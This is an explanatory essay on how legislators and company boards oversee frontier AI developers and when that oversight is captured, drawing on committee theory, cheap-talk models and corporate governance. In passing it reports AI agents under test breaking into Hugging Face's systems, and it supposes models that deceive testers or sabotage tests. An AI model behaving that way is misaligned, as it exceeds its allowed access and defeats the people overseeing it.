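# Incentives and capture in the oversight of AI developers by legislatures and company boards

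## Who oversees AI developers and what capture means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are overseen by legislators, who act for the public, and by their own directors, who act for the owners and, at a few firms, for a written mission such as making sure the technology benefits humanity. Both groups have to find out what the company is doing and then act on what they find. Together, these two tasks are usually called monitoring.

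Oversight by legislatures and company boards rests on a public-interest assumption that overseers use their powers for the general good, or for the stated mission, rather than for narrower interests. This is open to doubt because legislators need votes and money, directors need support to keep their seats, and AI companies have much to offer both. The doubts matter most for frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

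### Voters, legislators and committees

US voters elect the whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate every two years. Members do most of their oversight of an industry in committees, which can hold hearings, draft and amend bills, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Members of the majority party chair the committees, which gives that party the power to keep a bill, hearing or witness from going forward. This power is known as gatekeeping, and a bill that the chair never schedules usually dies.

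Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was constrained by that power in August 2026. Weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Casar wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath. Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness (The Next Web, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, 2026), so Casar had to ask the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. On their own, Casar and like-minded members could only write letters. The letter to OpenAI had 23 numbered questions and a deadline, but the company was free to ignore it.

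Congressional committees differ in who can issue a subpoena. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), which covers the Congress that ends in January 2027, most House committees let the chair decide, at most after consulting or notifying the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Most Senate committees require the chair to get the ranking member's agreement or win a committee vote. The table lists these rules alongside each committee's jurisdiction, drawn mostly from a May 2026 guide for congressional staff by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

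| Committee | Remit that bears on AI | Who can authorize a subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Interstate commerce, science policy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the standards agency NIST | Chair, if the ranking member approves or does not object within 72 hours; otherwise a committee vote |
| Senate Homeland Security | Federal cybersecurity, the workings of government itself | Chair alone, normally after 72 hours' notice |
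| Senate Judiciary | The Justice Department; has advanced a plan to license advanced AI | Chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| Senate Banking | Export controls, including those on AI chips | Chair with the ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| House Energy and Commerce | The Commerce and Energy departments, the FTC | Chair alone, after notifying the ranking member |
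| House Science | NIST, civilian research | Chair alone, after notifying the ranking member |
| House Judiciary | Courts, copyright, the Justice Department | Chair alone, after consulting the ranking member |
| House Homeland Security | Domestic security, cybersecurity | Chair alone, after notifying the ranking member |
| House Foreign Affairs | Export controls | Chair alone, after consulting the ranking member |
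| House Oversight | Investigations across government and business | Chair alone |
| Armed Services (both chambers) | Military AI | A majority vote; the chair cannot act alone |

No committee in the table can order a developer to fix a model, delay a release or stop a training run. Such an order requires a new law, or an agency with powers under an existing one. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the FTC, for example, sent its own subpoenas to both companies in autumn 2026. No single committee has full responsibility for AI either. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had not decided by early December whether to create a new Senate committee with that responsibility.

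Legislatures' power to make people testify has limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to a Senate subcommittee hearing on the Hugging Face break-in (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Days later, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed only after the council threatened subpoenas (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing*, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena (dpa-AFX, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026).

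A congressional subpoena carries more legal force, but a House committee cannot enforce one alone. The full House has to vote, typically to hold the witness in contempt of Congress. If the House seeks criminal charges, the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. President Trump's executive order of November 20, 2026 also seeks to limit the information that lawmakers can get from federal agencies and contractors, according to The Irish Times' *Democrats signal plan to investigate corruption claims against Trump administration* (2026). Jamie Raskin, the Maryland Democrat in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee, said the order had "all the force of an inter-office memo". Still, a developer that sells to the government might cite it as a reason to withhold documents.

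Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. The law firm Holland & Knight's *The Table Is Set* (2026) warned corporate clients that inquiries Democrats began in the minority would then be backed by subpoena power. Robert Garcia of California is likely to chair House Oversight. The minority there can place "little meaningful limitation" on the chair's discretion, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*.

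In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government needs the confidence of the elected chamber to stay in office, and ministers usually sit in that chamber. As a result, the majority on a committee often belongs to the same party as the ministers it questions. The government also drafts most of the bills that pass and controls most of the timetable, so a committee chair is far less able to block a bill than a chair in the US Congress.

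### Owners, directors and the chief executive

Oversight inside a company starts with whoever elects the board of directors. In an ordinary US corporation, that is the shareholders, who usually vote once a year on candidates the board itself nominated. Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them by majority vote. They can also approve or reject large deals and share issues. But directors work part-time, and they learn nearly everything they know about the company from the managers they are supposed to oversee. This is why investors value independent directors, whom the board judges to have no material tie to the company or its management.

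Frontier developers have rearranged the top of this chain in different ways. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he picks the directors who oversee him. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors, and the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures or halt a release. The trust and the foundation are both mission guardians, bodies that sit above or beside investors to protect the company's purpose.

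On paper, a board is a much stronger overseer than a legislature. Directors can ask for internal test results, and they can quickly stop a release or remove the chief executive without needing a second chamber's approval or facing a veto. But they owe their duties to the company, and the public has no vote on whether they stay. Legislative and board oversight seldom overlap. They nearly did on December 3, 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, suggested that the committee subpoena Nvidia's board as well, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

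### Three pulls on an overseer

An overseer can drift from the public interest for quite different reasons, and they leave different traces in the evidence.

A *particularistic aim* is a benefit for one group, firm or place at the public's expense, such as a clause that exempts a single developer from an audit rule. A *constituency interest* is what a legislator's own voters or district stand to gain or lose. A member whose district hosts a large data center may resist limits on AI because constituents work there, which the district would see as proper representation. A *self-serving aim* is the overseer's own gain, such as reelection, wealth, a later job at an AI company, a good reputation or, for a director, another term on the board.

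Real cases mix them. A company that wants an exemption pays for advertisements in a legislator's campaign, and the legislator then defends the exemption by talking about local jobs.

Capture is a lasting shift of oversight away from the public interest and toward the overseen party, caused by that party's own efforts. A legislator who protects a data center because local voters want it may be parochial but is not captured. If the developer chose the site to win that legislator's vote, the case begins to look like capture.

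### How to tell whether capture has happened

That definition adapts one from Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which is about industries and the government bodies that regulate them. They count a rule as captured only when its drift is consistent or repeated and comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Their definition covers legislatures as well as agencies. Applying it to company boards extends it, with management taking the place of the industry.

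Carpenter and Moss hold that anyone who alleges capture ought to do three things:

1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry.
3. Show that the industry acted, on purpose, to get that movement, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

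People tend to skip the last step. Carpenter and Moss's best example is an 1892 letter to a railroad president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, predicting that such a commission would side with the railroads more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

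Speaker Johnson may have been captured in the Casar episode, but no one has shown that he was. In June 2026 Altman came to Washington and urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting very good and productive, and spoke of a "light touch" framework. In August the hearing that Casar wanted depended on Johnson, and The Next Web saw no sign of movement. Johnson's stated view suited Altman's company, but there is no evidence that Altman changed his mind. A Republican speaker with a Republican president who is wary of regulation might well have said the same without the meeting.

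This standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases because intent is rarely documented. Intent is especially hard to find in what they and their contributor James Kwak call cultural capture, where overseers come to share the industry's assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss accept that some cases will be missed because they think people allege capture far too often.

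Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefit to the public but the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rule or wholly replacing it. Capture can also remove rules. In *corrosive capture*, firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, sometimes through preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Carpenter and Moss add a caution that is important for Congress, which is that loosening is less likely to count as capture when voters have endorsed it at repeated elections than when an agency does it on its own.

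### A public interest that people dispute

The first step of the test is already difficult for AI. Some people put safety first. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence, and in a September 2026 poll reported by AP, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. President Trump puts growth first and treats the industry as a driver of the stock market. Casar has asked for hearings and introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment. People use national security to argue both for racing ahead of China and for export controls that cost American chipmakers sales.

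All of these are public interests. A member who votes for a lighter safety rule because it will bring cheaper medicine sooner may be wrong, but the vote alone is not evidence of capture.

Carpenter and Moss offer two ways to determine the public interest, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit analysis of welfare economics, but don't choose between them. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, Carpenter suggests a third, which is to check whether policy has departed from the statutes Congress has passed. This is a sensible test for food or airlines, but it is of little use for frontier AI because Congress is still debating what the basic federal statute should contain. Company boards are easier to judge in this respect. A company with a public purpose has written it down, so an outsider can compare the board's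 decisions with the text, though the text may be vague.

### What else could explain weak oversight

Most bills fail regardless of what companies want, because either chamber, a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto can block them. There are also four other alternative explanations to capture, and each has to be ruled out with evidence case by case.

Overseers may go easy on a developer simply because they lack the expertise to know what to ask. No regulator caught any of the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026, and Congress learned most of what it knew from the companies. If lack of expertise explains the leniency, we would expect overseers to be too harsh about as often as too lenient, and good independent advice to change their votes. But companies are often the best source of advice. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, uses a formal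 model to argue that the chance to sway an official can lead an industry to supply more information, so shielding the official completely is not always best.

*Party strategy.* Leaders of the majority may block a hearing because it would embarrass their president, and the minority may demand one for the same reason. If so, positions should follow party lines and shift when control of the committees changes, which the January 2027 handover will test. Party does not explain every position, though. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) notes that this sets him against much of his party and the White House.

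At Hawley's September hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought it odd to assume that a government that restricts its own internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked, as Liu reported. The fear of losing to China looks sincere in both parties, but companies also have strong reason to encourage it. Determining whether lobbyists planted a belief or merely welcomed it is about the hardest problem in this area.

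Some people with no evident stake in the matter honestly think lighter rules are better. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. Ball proposes instead that developers could volunteer for inspection by government-licensed private bodies and, in return, get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An AI company might like that deal very much, but its approval wouldn't be evidence for or against Ball's argument. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that courts applying ordinary law on fraud, injury and contract can handle most of the problems AI brings.

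Part of Dickinson's case is about capture. Big technology firms are organized and the public is not, so Dickinson expects the firms to shape any AI statute to favor themselves and disadvantage smaller rivals. On that view, strict-looking laws are the ones to suspect of capture. This is the older form of the worry. Carpenter and Moss note that the capture theorists of the mid-twentieth century mainly feared rules that kept newcomers out, and that alarm over weakened rules is more recent.

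## Theories of why legislators monitor

To show that a company distorted a legislator's oversight, one needs some idea of what the legislator would have done without the company's influence. Political scientists have several theories about this, nearly all of them based on the US Congress and on older subjects such as dams, farm subsidies and federal agencies. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) argues that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars used to think. Scholars disagree about why members do this, and each theory leads to a different guess about which legislators will oversee AI developers and how hard they will try.

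### Members who trade favors

Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, give what is known as the distributive account. Members want reelection, and they get it by serving groups concentrated in their districts, such as farmers or miners. Almost no group has a majority in Congress, so members have to trade support, and these trades are hard to enforce. For example, members who want dams might trade votes with members who want a regulatory agency that will protect their constituents for decades. Once the dams are built, their supporters can find new partners and abolish the agency.

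Weingast and Marshall argue that committees solve this problem because only the committee in charge of a subject can bring a bill on it to the floor. If the agency's supporters control that committee, they can refuse to report a bill that would abolish the agency. Members therefore trade influence over whole subjects instead of individual votes. A farm-state member, for example, leaves ports to others in return for more influence over crops. Newcomers ask for the committees that matter to their constituents. They have reason to be realistic, because someone who asks for the most powerful committee and loses may be assigned to one that nobody wants, which in that period meant Post Office.

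Committees would then fill up with preference outliers, members whose preferences differ markedly from those of the whole chamber. Weingast and Marshall found this pattern in 1978 data. Krehbiel's *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?* (1990) confirmed it for only a few committees. *The Committee Outlier Debate* reexamined the evidence and attributed much of the earlier result to methods that had been carried out incorrectly.

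If the distributive account holds for AI, members whose districts host developers, chip plants or data centers will seek seats on the committees that handle AI and go easy on those local employers. Weingast and Marshall cite a study of the FTC, one of the few agencies with any power over AI companies. In that study, Faith, Leavens and Tollison (1982) examined where the targets of the commission's antitrust suits were located and found that firms in the districts of members who oversaw it were sued less often than expected. Unless the firms sought this treatment, it reflected constituency interest rather than capture.

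Weingast and Marshall's account fits AI badly. Farms and dams lie in hundreds of districts, but the frontier developers have their headquarters in a handful, mostly around San Francisco, so few members have a developer to protect. Data centers are more widespread, but the people who live near them care about jobs and electricity bills, which have little to do with whether a lab tests its models properly. No committee has sole control of AI either, so members can't reliably trade influence over it. Weingast and Marshall also expect committee control to keep policy stable until there is a large political shift. That stability helps a farmer planning next year's crop, but for AI it could leave in force rules that Congress wrote for models nobody uses any more.

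### Members who learn for the chamber

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, ask why a House majority sometimes agrees to consider a bill under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, when it could refuse. Under a closed rule, members must either accept the committee's version or keep the law as it is.

In the informational account, members often don't know what a law will do once it passes. A committee can find out by holding hearings, hiring staff and issuing subpoenas, but this takes effort. If the chamber then rewrites every bill to its own taste, the committee gains little from the work and stops doing it. The chamber therefore lets the committee have some of what it wants in return for a better-informed law. This bargain is worthwhile for the chamber only if the committee's wishes are fairly close to its own, so the chamber has no informational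 reason to form committees full of outliers. Krehbiel's difficulty in finding such committees supports this account.

On this view, a chamber that took AI seriously would assign the subject to members whose views are near the middle of the chamber, give them technical staff and limit floor amendments to their bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe the House doing roughly this for energy in the 1970s, after several sessions had ended without a national energy law. It created an Ad Hoc Committee on Energy with its own staff and with members more moderate than those of many of the committees that had been fighting over the subject. A special rule let only the new committee offer amendments, and the legislation passed. Senators now considering a committee for AI could follow the same approach.

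### How much a biased adviser can reveal

The informational account depends on how much a listener can learn from an expert whose goals differ from the listener's. Gilligan and Krehbiel took the mathematics from Crawford and Sobel (1982), and a small version can be worked out by hand.

Let *w* be the right amount of freedom to give AI developers, on a scale from 0 (the government must license every model) to 1 (no special rules). An adviser knows *w*. The chamber knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It chooses a policy *y*, and its loss is (*y* − *w*)², so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The adviser wants the policy to be *w* + *b*, where *b* is a bias toward more freedom that everyone knows about. The adviser can say anything without penalty and cannot prove any of it.

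If the adviser stays silent, the chamber's best choice is the middle, 1/2, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Exact reports can't improve on this, because if the chamber believed them, the adviser would report *w* + *b*, the chamber would learn to subtract *b*, and the adviser would start adding more.

A vaguer report can work. Let the adviser say only "low" when *w* is below some cut *c*, and "high" when it is above. The chamber then picks the middle of the stretch it has heard about, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". For the adviser to have no reason to lie, someone whose *w* falls exactly on the cut must like the two policies equally. That adviser's favorite policy, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

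*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

The cut has to be above 0, so a two-message report is credible only if *b* is below 1/4.

With *b* = 0.1, a cut at 0.3 removes the adviser's incentive to misreport. The chamber chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". An adviser who knows that *w* is 0.25 wants a policy of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully says "low". If the cut were at the midpoint, 0.5, the two policies would be 0.25 and 0.75. An adviser who knows that *w* is 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and so would falsely say "high".

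A stretch of length *L* adds *L*³/12 to the expected loss, so the chamber's total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the adviser. With *b* = 0.3, the formula puts the cut at −0.1, which is outside the scale. Wherever the chamber drew a line, an adviser just below it would say "high", so the chamber learns nothing and its loss stays at 0.083.

| Adviser's bias | Most detailed credible report | Chamber's expected loss |
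|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | Two messages, cut at 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | Two messages, cut at 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | Three messages, cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0 | The exact value | 0 |

If the adviser is a committee whose members lean slightly toward the industry because of data centers in their districts, with a bias of 0.1, the chamber should still listen to it. The chamber can do even better under a closed rule, which bars it from amending the committee's bill. If existing law is at the midpoint, 1/2, Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas give the chamber an expected loss of about 0.015 under a closed rule, half its loss when it can amend. However, policy ends up tilted by 0.1 on average toward what the committee wants.

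The closed rule, which bars the chamber from amending the committee's bill, also gives the committee more reason to study. To learn the truth, the committee would put in effort worth up to about 0.088 under the closed rule, compared with about 0.053 when the chamber can amend freely. If the committee's bias exceeds roughly 0.2, however, the chamber loses more from the tilt in policy toward the committee than it gains from the extra knowledge, and it should keep its right to amend.

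A chamber that defers to a mildly pro-industry committee may be accepting some bias in policy in exchange for information that is worth it. An outsider who saw only the bias could easily mistake it for capture.

When the adviser is a company witness, its bias is probably larger than a committee's, because a developer bears the full cost of a safety rule but only part of the cost of an accident. If the bias is 0.3, the chamber learns nothing from a statement that light rules would be safe, even if it is true. If the bias is 0.1, an admission that developers need close supervision is more informative than a reassurance, because the message "low" narrows *w* to the bottom 30% of the scale, while "high" leaves the other 70% open.

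An oath changes this only a little, because prosecutors can prove a lie about a test result but hardly ever a lie about how much freedom is safe. Mistrust also hurts the company, whose own expected loss is about 0.041 at a bias of 0.1 and 0.173 at a bias of 0.3. A developer with good news therefore has a reason to give a committee logs it can check, and the limits in the example do not apply to such evidence.

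The model also fits AI imperfectly in other ways. It assumes that the adviser knows *w*, but developers are often surprised by their own systems. The truth also changes, so a committee that studies for a year may become expert in last year's systems. And nobody can be sure of the direction of a company's bias, since some companies may prefer strict rules.

Rivalry between companies could help legislators. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) showed that a listener gains from hearing a second expert when the two are biased in opposite directions, but gains nothing when both are biased in the same direction. Anthropic wants tight controls on the export of AI chips to China and the chipmaker Nvidia has fought them, so a committee learns more from questioning both than from questioning either alone. On issues where most developers want the same thing, such as less product liability,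 a committee may learn no more from four chief executives than from one.

### Members who protect the party

The partisan account in Cox and McCubbins's *Legislative Leviathan* describes parties in the House, especially the majority party, as a kind of "legislative cartel" that seizes the House's power to make its own rules. Members of a party run under one label, so any of them can lose a seat because of a record that embarrasses the party. Members therefore give special powers to committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, and expect them to use these powers for the party. In Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen's summary of the theory, the majority rarely loses on the floor when its leaders do this well.

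Cox and McCubbins point out in *Setting the Agenda* that Congress votes on many issues, so a party that can keep some of them from a vote may change the overall result a great deal. This may be true even if every bill that reaches the floor has to satisfy the members in the middle, whatever the party's leaders want.

This kind of gatekeeping could explain much of the silence on AI. Hawley and the Republican leadership disagree about developer liability, and bringing a divisive bill to the floor would expose the split.

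Committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents (MacDonald and McGrath 2016), and investigating a president of the other party is a tempting way to do so. If the theory is right, from January 2027 Democratic chairs will be keen to investigate the Trump administration's dealings with AI companies and much less keen on any AI bill that splits Democrats.

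The witness list is also likely to change, since the chair has the final say over most of it. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled records of 755,540 witnesses who testified between 1960 and 2018. When different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, committees called proportionately fewer agency officials and more people from think tanks, universities and Congress itself. In 2027 this would give academics and policy institutes more influence over AI, so it would matter more who funds them.

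Theories that legislators monitor to protect their party's shared reputation explain least on issues where the parties have no settled position, and neither party has one on AI yet. Their positions may also change after the next major incident, well before voters can judge them in an election.

### Patrols and alarms

Whatever their motive for monitoring, legislators have to find out what agencies are doing. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways of doing so. In *police-patrol* oversight, a committee looks for problems on its own initiative by sampling an agency's decisions and calling in its officials. In *fire-alarm* oversight, Congress writes procedures that let affected people see what an agency is doing, complain and go to court. It then responds to the complaints.

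McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, which inspects agencies on Congress's own initiative. Patrols waste time on agencies that are behaving well, while answering a complaint wins the gratitude of whoever made it. A committee that looks idle may therefore be doing its job, because an agency that expects complaints has a reason to follow the law. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that Congress is poorly designed for oversight but that its oversight still has a significant effect on agencies.

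Alarms work when a decision hurts someone who notices. The Hugging Face break-in had an outside victim. The same behavior confined to OpenAI's own computers would have had none, and the same goes for a model that deceives its testers or a safety test that a team skips to meet a deadline. The people who could pull an alarm in these cases all have something to lose or something to gain:

- Employees see the most. They also risk their jobs and often their shares, and may have signed confidentiality agreements.
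- Outside evaluators see what the company shows them, and a company that dislikes their reports can stop inviting them.
- Rival developers know what to look for but can't see inside, and they profit from the alarm whether or not there is a fire.
- Users and independent researchers can examine only the models that a company has released.
- The company itself knows, and will normally report against its own interest only if a law requires it to or the news is going to come out anyway.

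*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews why the motives of the "sentinels" who raise alarms matter. Drawing on the economist Canice Prendergast, it notes that someone wrongly refused a benefit complains, but someone wrongly given one does not. Similarly, an AI developer will protest to Congress whenever an agency is too strict, but the people put at risk by a lenient agency probably won't know. Members who only answer alarms would therefore hear one side's complaints and push the agency toward leniency, even if they were honest and received no money.

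Cameron and Gordon also describe a crying-wolf problem, in which a sentinel with extreme views sounds the alarm too often and the overseer stops listening. Campaigners who treat every new model as an emergency run this risk. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, voters can learn a lot from a challenger's alarm about an incumbent, but only if they can check it with almost no effort. Legislators have more time than voters, but they still can't easily check a claim that a model sabotaged a test without the company's logs. A committee usually needs a subpoena or a disclosure law to get those logs, and it is then patrolling again instead of relying on alarms.

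Someone in Congress must also decide to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that scholars know far more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about why individual legislators step in.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

In 1971, the economist George Stigler explained why regulation might so often favor industry. He concluded, in a line quoted by Dickinson, that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." His reasoning is that the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread across the public. Suppose a loophole is worth $500 million to each of three developers and costs each of 300 million Americans $10. The public loses $3 billion so that the companies can gain $1.5 billion. Each company would spend tens of millions to get the loophole, but hardly anyone would give up an evening to save $10. Three companies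 can also coordinate much more easily than 300 million people can.

Stigler's argument doesn't explain why industries don't get everything they want. In a 1976 paper, Sam Peltzman described a politician who wants votes and can take money or support from either side. Each extra favor to the industry brings in a little less support than the one before and angers a few more voters. The politician stops when another favor would lose as much support as it gains, so the industry gets a good deal but less than it asked for. If the public begins to care more, the politician stops sooner. By this logic, AI developers should get fewer favors as AI becomes an issue people vote on.

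Few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI, which makes it easy for the companies to organize. But the theory treats the industry as a unit, and AI companies often want opposite things. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices, while technology trade groups opposed it. When companies split like this, a legislator who helps one disappoints another, and the public may get a better law because neither side can get everything it wants. Companies could still unite where they agree, such as on keeping their internal models out of view. They would then face little organized opposition, and their public disputes could hide the agreement.

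The diffuse side has an additional problem with AI. Someone who overpays for an airline ticket can at least see the price. A weak safety rule makes later harm somewhat more likely, and people have no similar way to see that increase in risk.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This is hard to explain if lobbying works by buying votes or changing minds, because companies should then target their opponents or the undecided. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist who supplies research, drafts amendments and counts votes in effect gives a legislator free extra staff for one issue, so the legislator does more work on it without changing position.

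Safety campaigners do this too, as companies do. The Future of Life Institute's guide for congressional staff is a subsidy in this sense, because it saves sympathetic offices the work of finding out which committee handles what.

Outside help is worth more to members of Congress when Congress has less expertise of its own. In 1995, a new Republican majority in the House led cuts that closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on information from within Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Members without in-house experts have more reason to accept help from whoever offers it, and the people best placed to help with frontier models usually work for developers.

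If lobbying works as a subsidy, capture is harder to prove. Investigators would normally check whether a legislator's votes changed after the legislator met with a company, but on this theory they wouldn't. The company would instead influence which bills moved and which ones their sponsors never got round to. Carpenter and Moss's test can still cover this, but investigators would have to study how members spent their time as well as how they voted.

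Rival AI companies can each help their own allies in Congress. As a result, Congress might see many well-drafted AI bills and pass very few of them. The theory also fits AI less well because the subject is so new. Hall and Deardorff took members' goals as given, which is reasonable for abortion or farm subsidies. But many members had no view on how to test an AI model until someone explained it to them, and if that person worked for a developer, the developer may have supplied the goal as well as the help.

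## Theories of why directors monitor

A director who owns 0.1% of a company and spends a month stopping a blunder that would have cost it $100 million saves the other owners $99.9 million and saves herself $100,000. If the blunder would also have hurt outsiders, her share of the benefit is even smaller. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) without bearing most of the consequences. Managers are agents of the owners, and so are the directors who are supposed to check the managers.

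In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how large organizations survive when the people who run them bear little of the losses from their bad decisions. They divided decisions into four steps: proposing, approving, carrying out and checking. They argued that organizations that last, both companies and nonprofits, leave proposing and carrying out to managers and give approving and checking to other people, with a board at the top. At an AI developer, the team that wants to release a model would not also decide whether the model passed its safety tests.

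One theory is that outside directors monitor mainly for the sake of their reputations. Most are senior people at other organizations, and a board seat lets them advertise their judgment. Fama and Jensen thought this advertisement credible because directors' fees are small, while their reputations suffer badly if the company's controls fail and an outsider has to buy the company to fix it. The threat of a takeover is much weaker at frontier developers. Nobody can buy Meta against Mark Zuckerberg's wishes, and a buyer of OpenAI shares could not replace a board that the nonprofit appoints. Directors also build their reputations by serving shareholders, so this incentive may do little for the public when its interests differ from those of shareholders.

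Adding directors does not reliably solve the problem. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, point out that members of a team each work less as their share of the result falls, but that their total effort can rise or fall as the team grows. In their example, *N* directors split the benefit of their joint effort equally, and effort *e* imposes a personal burden of *e*^(γ+1)/(γ+1) on each. A higher γ means the burden climbs more steeply for someone already working hard. Each director stops where the burden of a little more effort, *e*^γ, equals the director's share of the benefit, 1/*N*, so total effort is *N*^(1−1/γ). With γ = 2, nine directors together put in three times as much effort as one director alone. With γ = 1/2, they put in a ninth as much. Nobody knows which value better describes a real board.

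Many directors do not see themselves as watchdogs. Adams and colleagues cite a survey, mostly of Europeans and Canadians, in which 75% of directors said they set strategy and overall direction, 45% said they oversaw top management and 23% described themselves as a watchdog for shareholders. Courts seldom give directors the motive they lack. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, its directors paid investors $168 million, of which insurance covered all but $13 million.

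### How a successful chief executive gets a weaker board

Chief executives often help to choose the directors who will judge them. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built a model of how such a board might still do its job, and of when it would stop. It runs as follows:

1. The company does well or badly, and the directors revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability.
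2. They either hire a replacement or bargain with the incumbent over pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board.
3. The resulting board decides whether to investigate the chief executive further, which takes effort. The more independent it is, the likelier it is to do so.
4. If it has investigated, it uses what it learned to keep or replace the chief executive.

A chief executive with a strong record is hard to replace and can bargain for higher pay or a less independent board. Directors find it cheaper to give way on independence, because they start from the level of vigilance they think best, and a small reduction from that level costs the company almost nothing. As an invented example, suppose that reducing vigilance by *d* costs the company *d*² million dollars. A reduction of 0.1 then costs $10,000, while a $100,000 raise costs the full $100,000. The chief executive wants to keep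 the job, and so values a weaker board far more than the directors mind conceding it.

Adams and colleagues review studies that fit this account. One found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer and held more shares. Another also linked the chief executive's bargaining power to fewer outside directors, though in its data longer service was weakly associated with more of them. These findings are correlations, and two of the three reviewers are Hermalin and Weisbach themselves.

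If this theory is right, a frontier developer's board will be most deferential just after a run of successful models. For an ordinary company that is partly sensible, because directors in the theory investigate to learn whether the chief executive is any good, and they can already tell from a good record. But a record of successful products is little evidence of whether the next, more capable model is safe. The weaker oversight also meets most of the definition of capture, because the overseen party brings it about through bargaining. To establish capture, one would still have to show that it harmed the public.

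### What a chief executive tells a strict board

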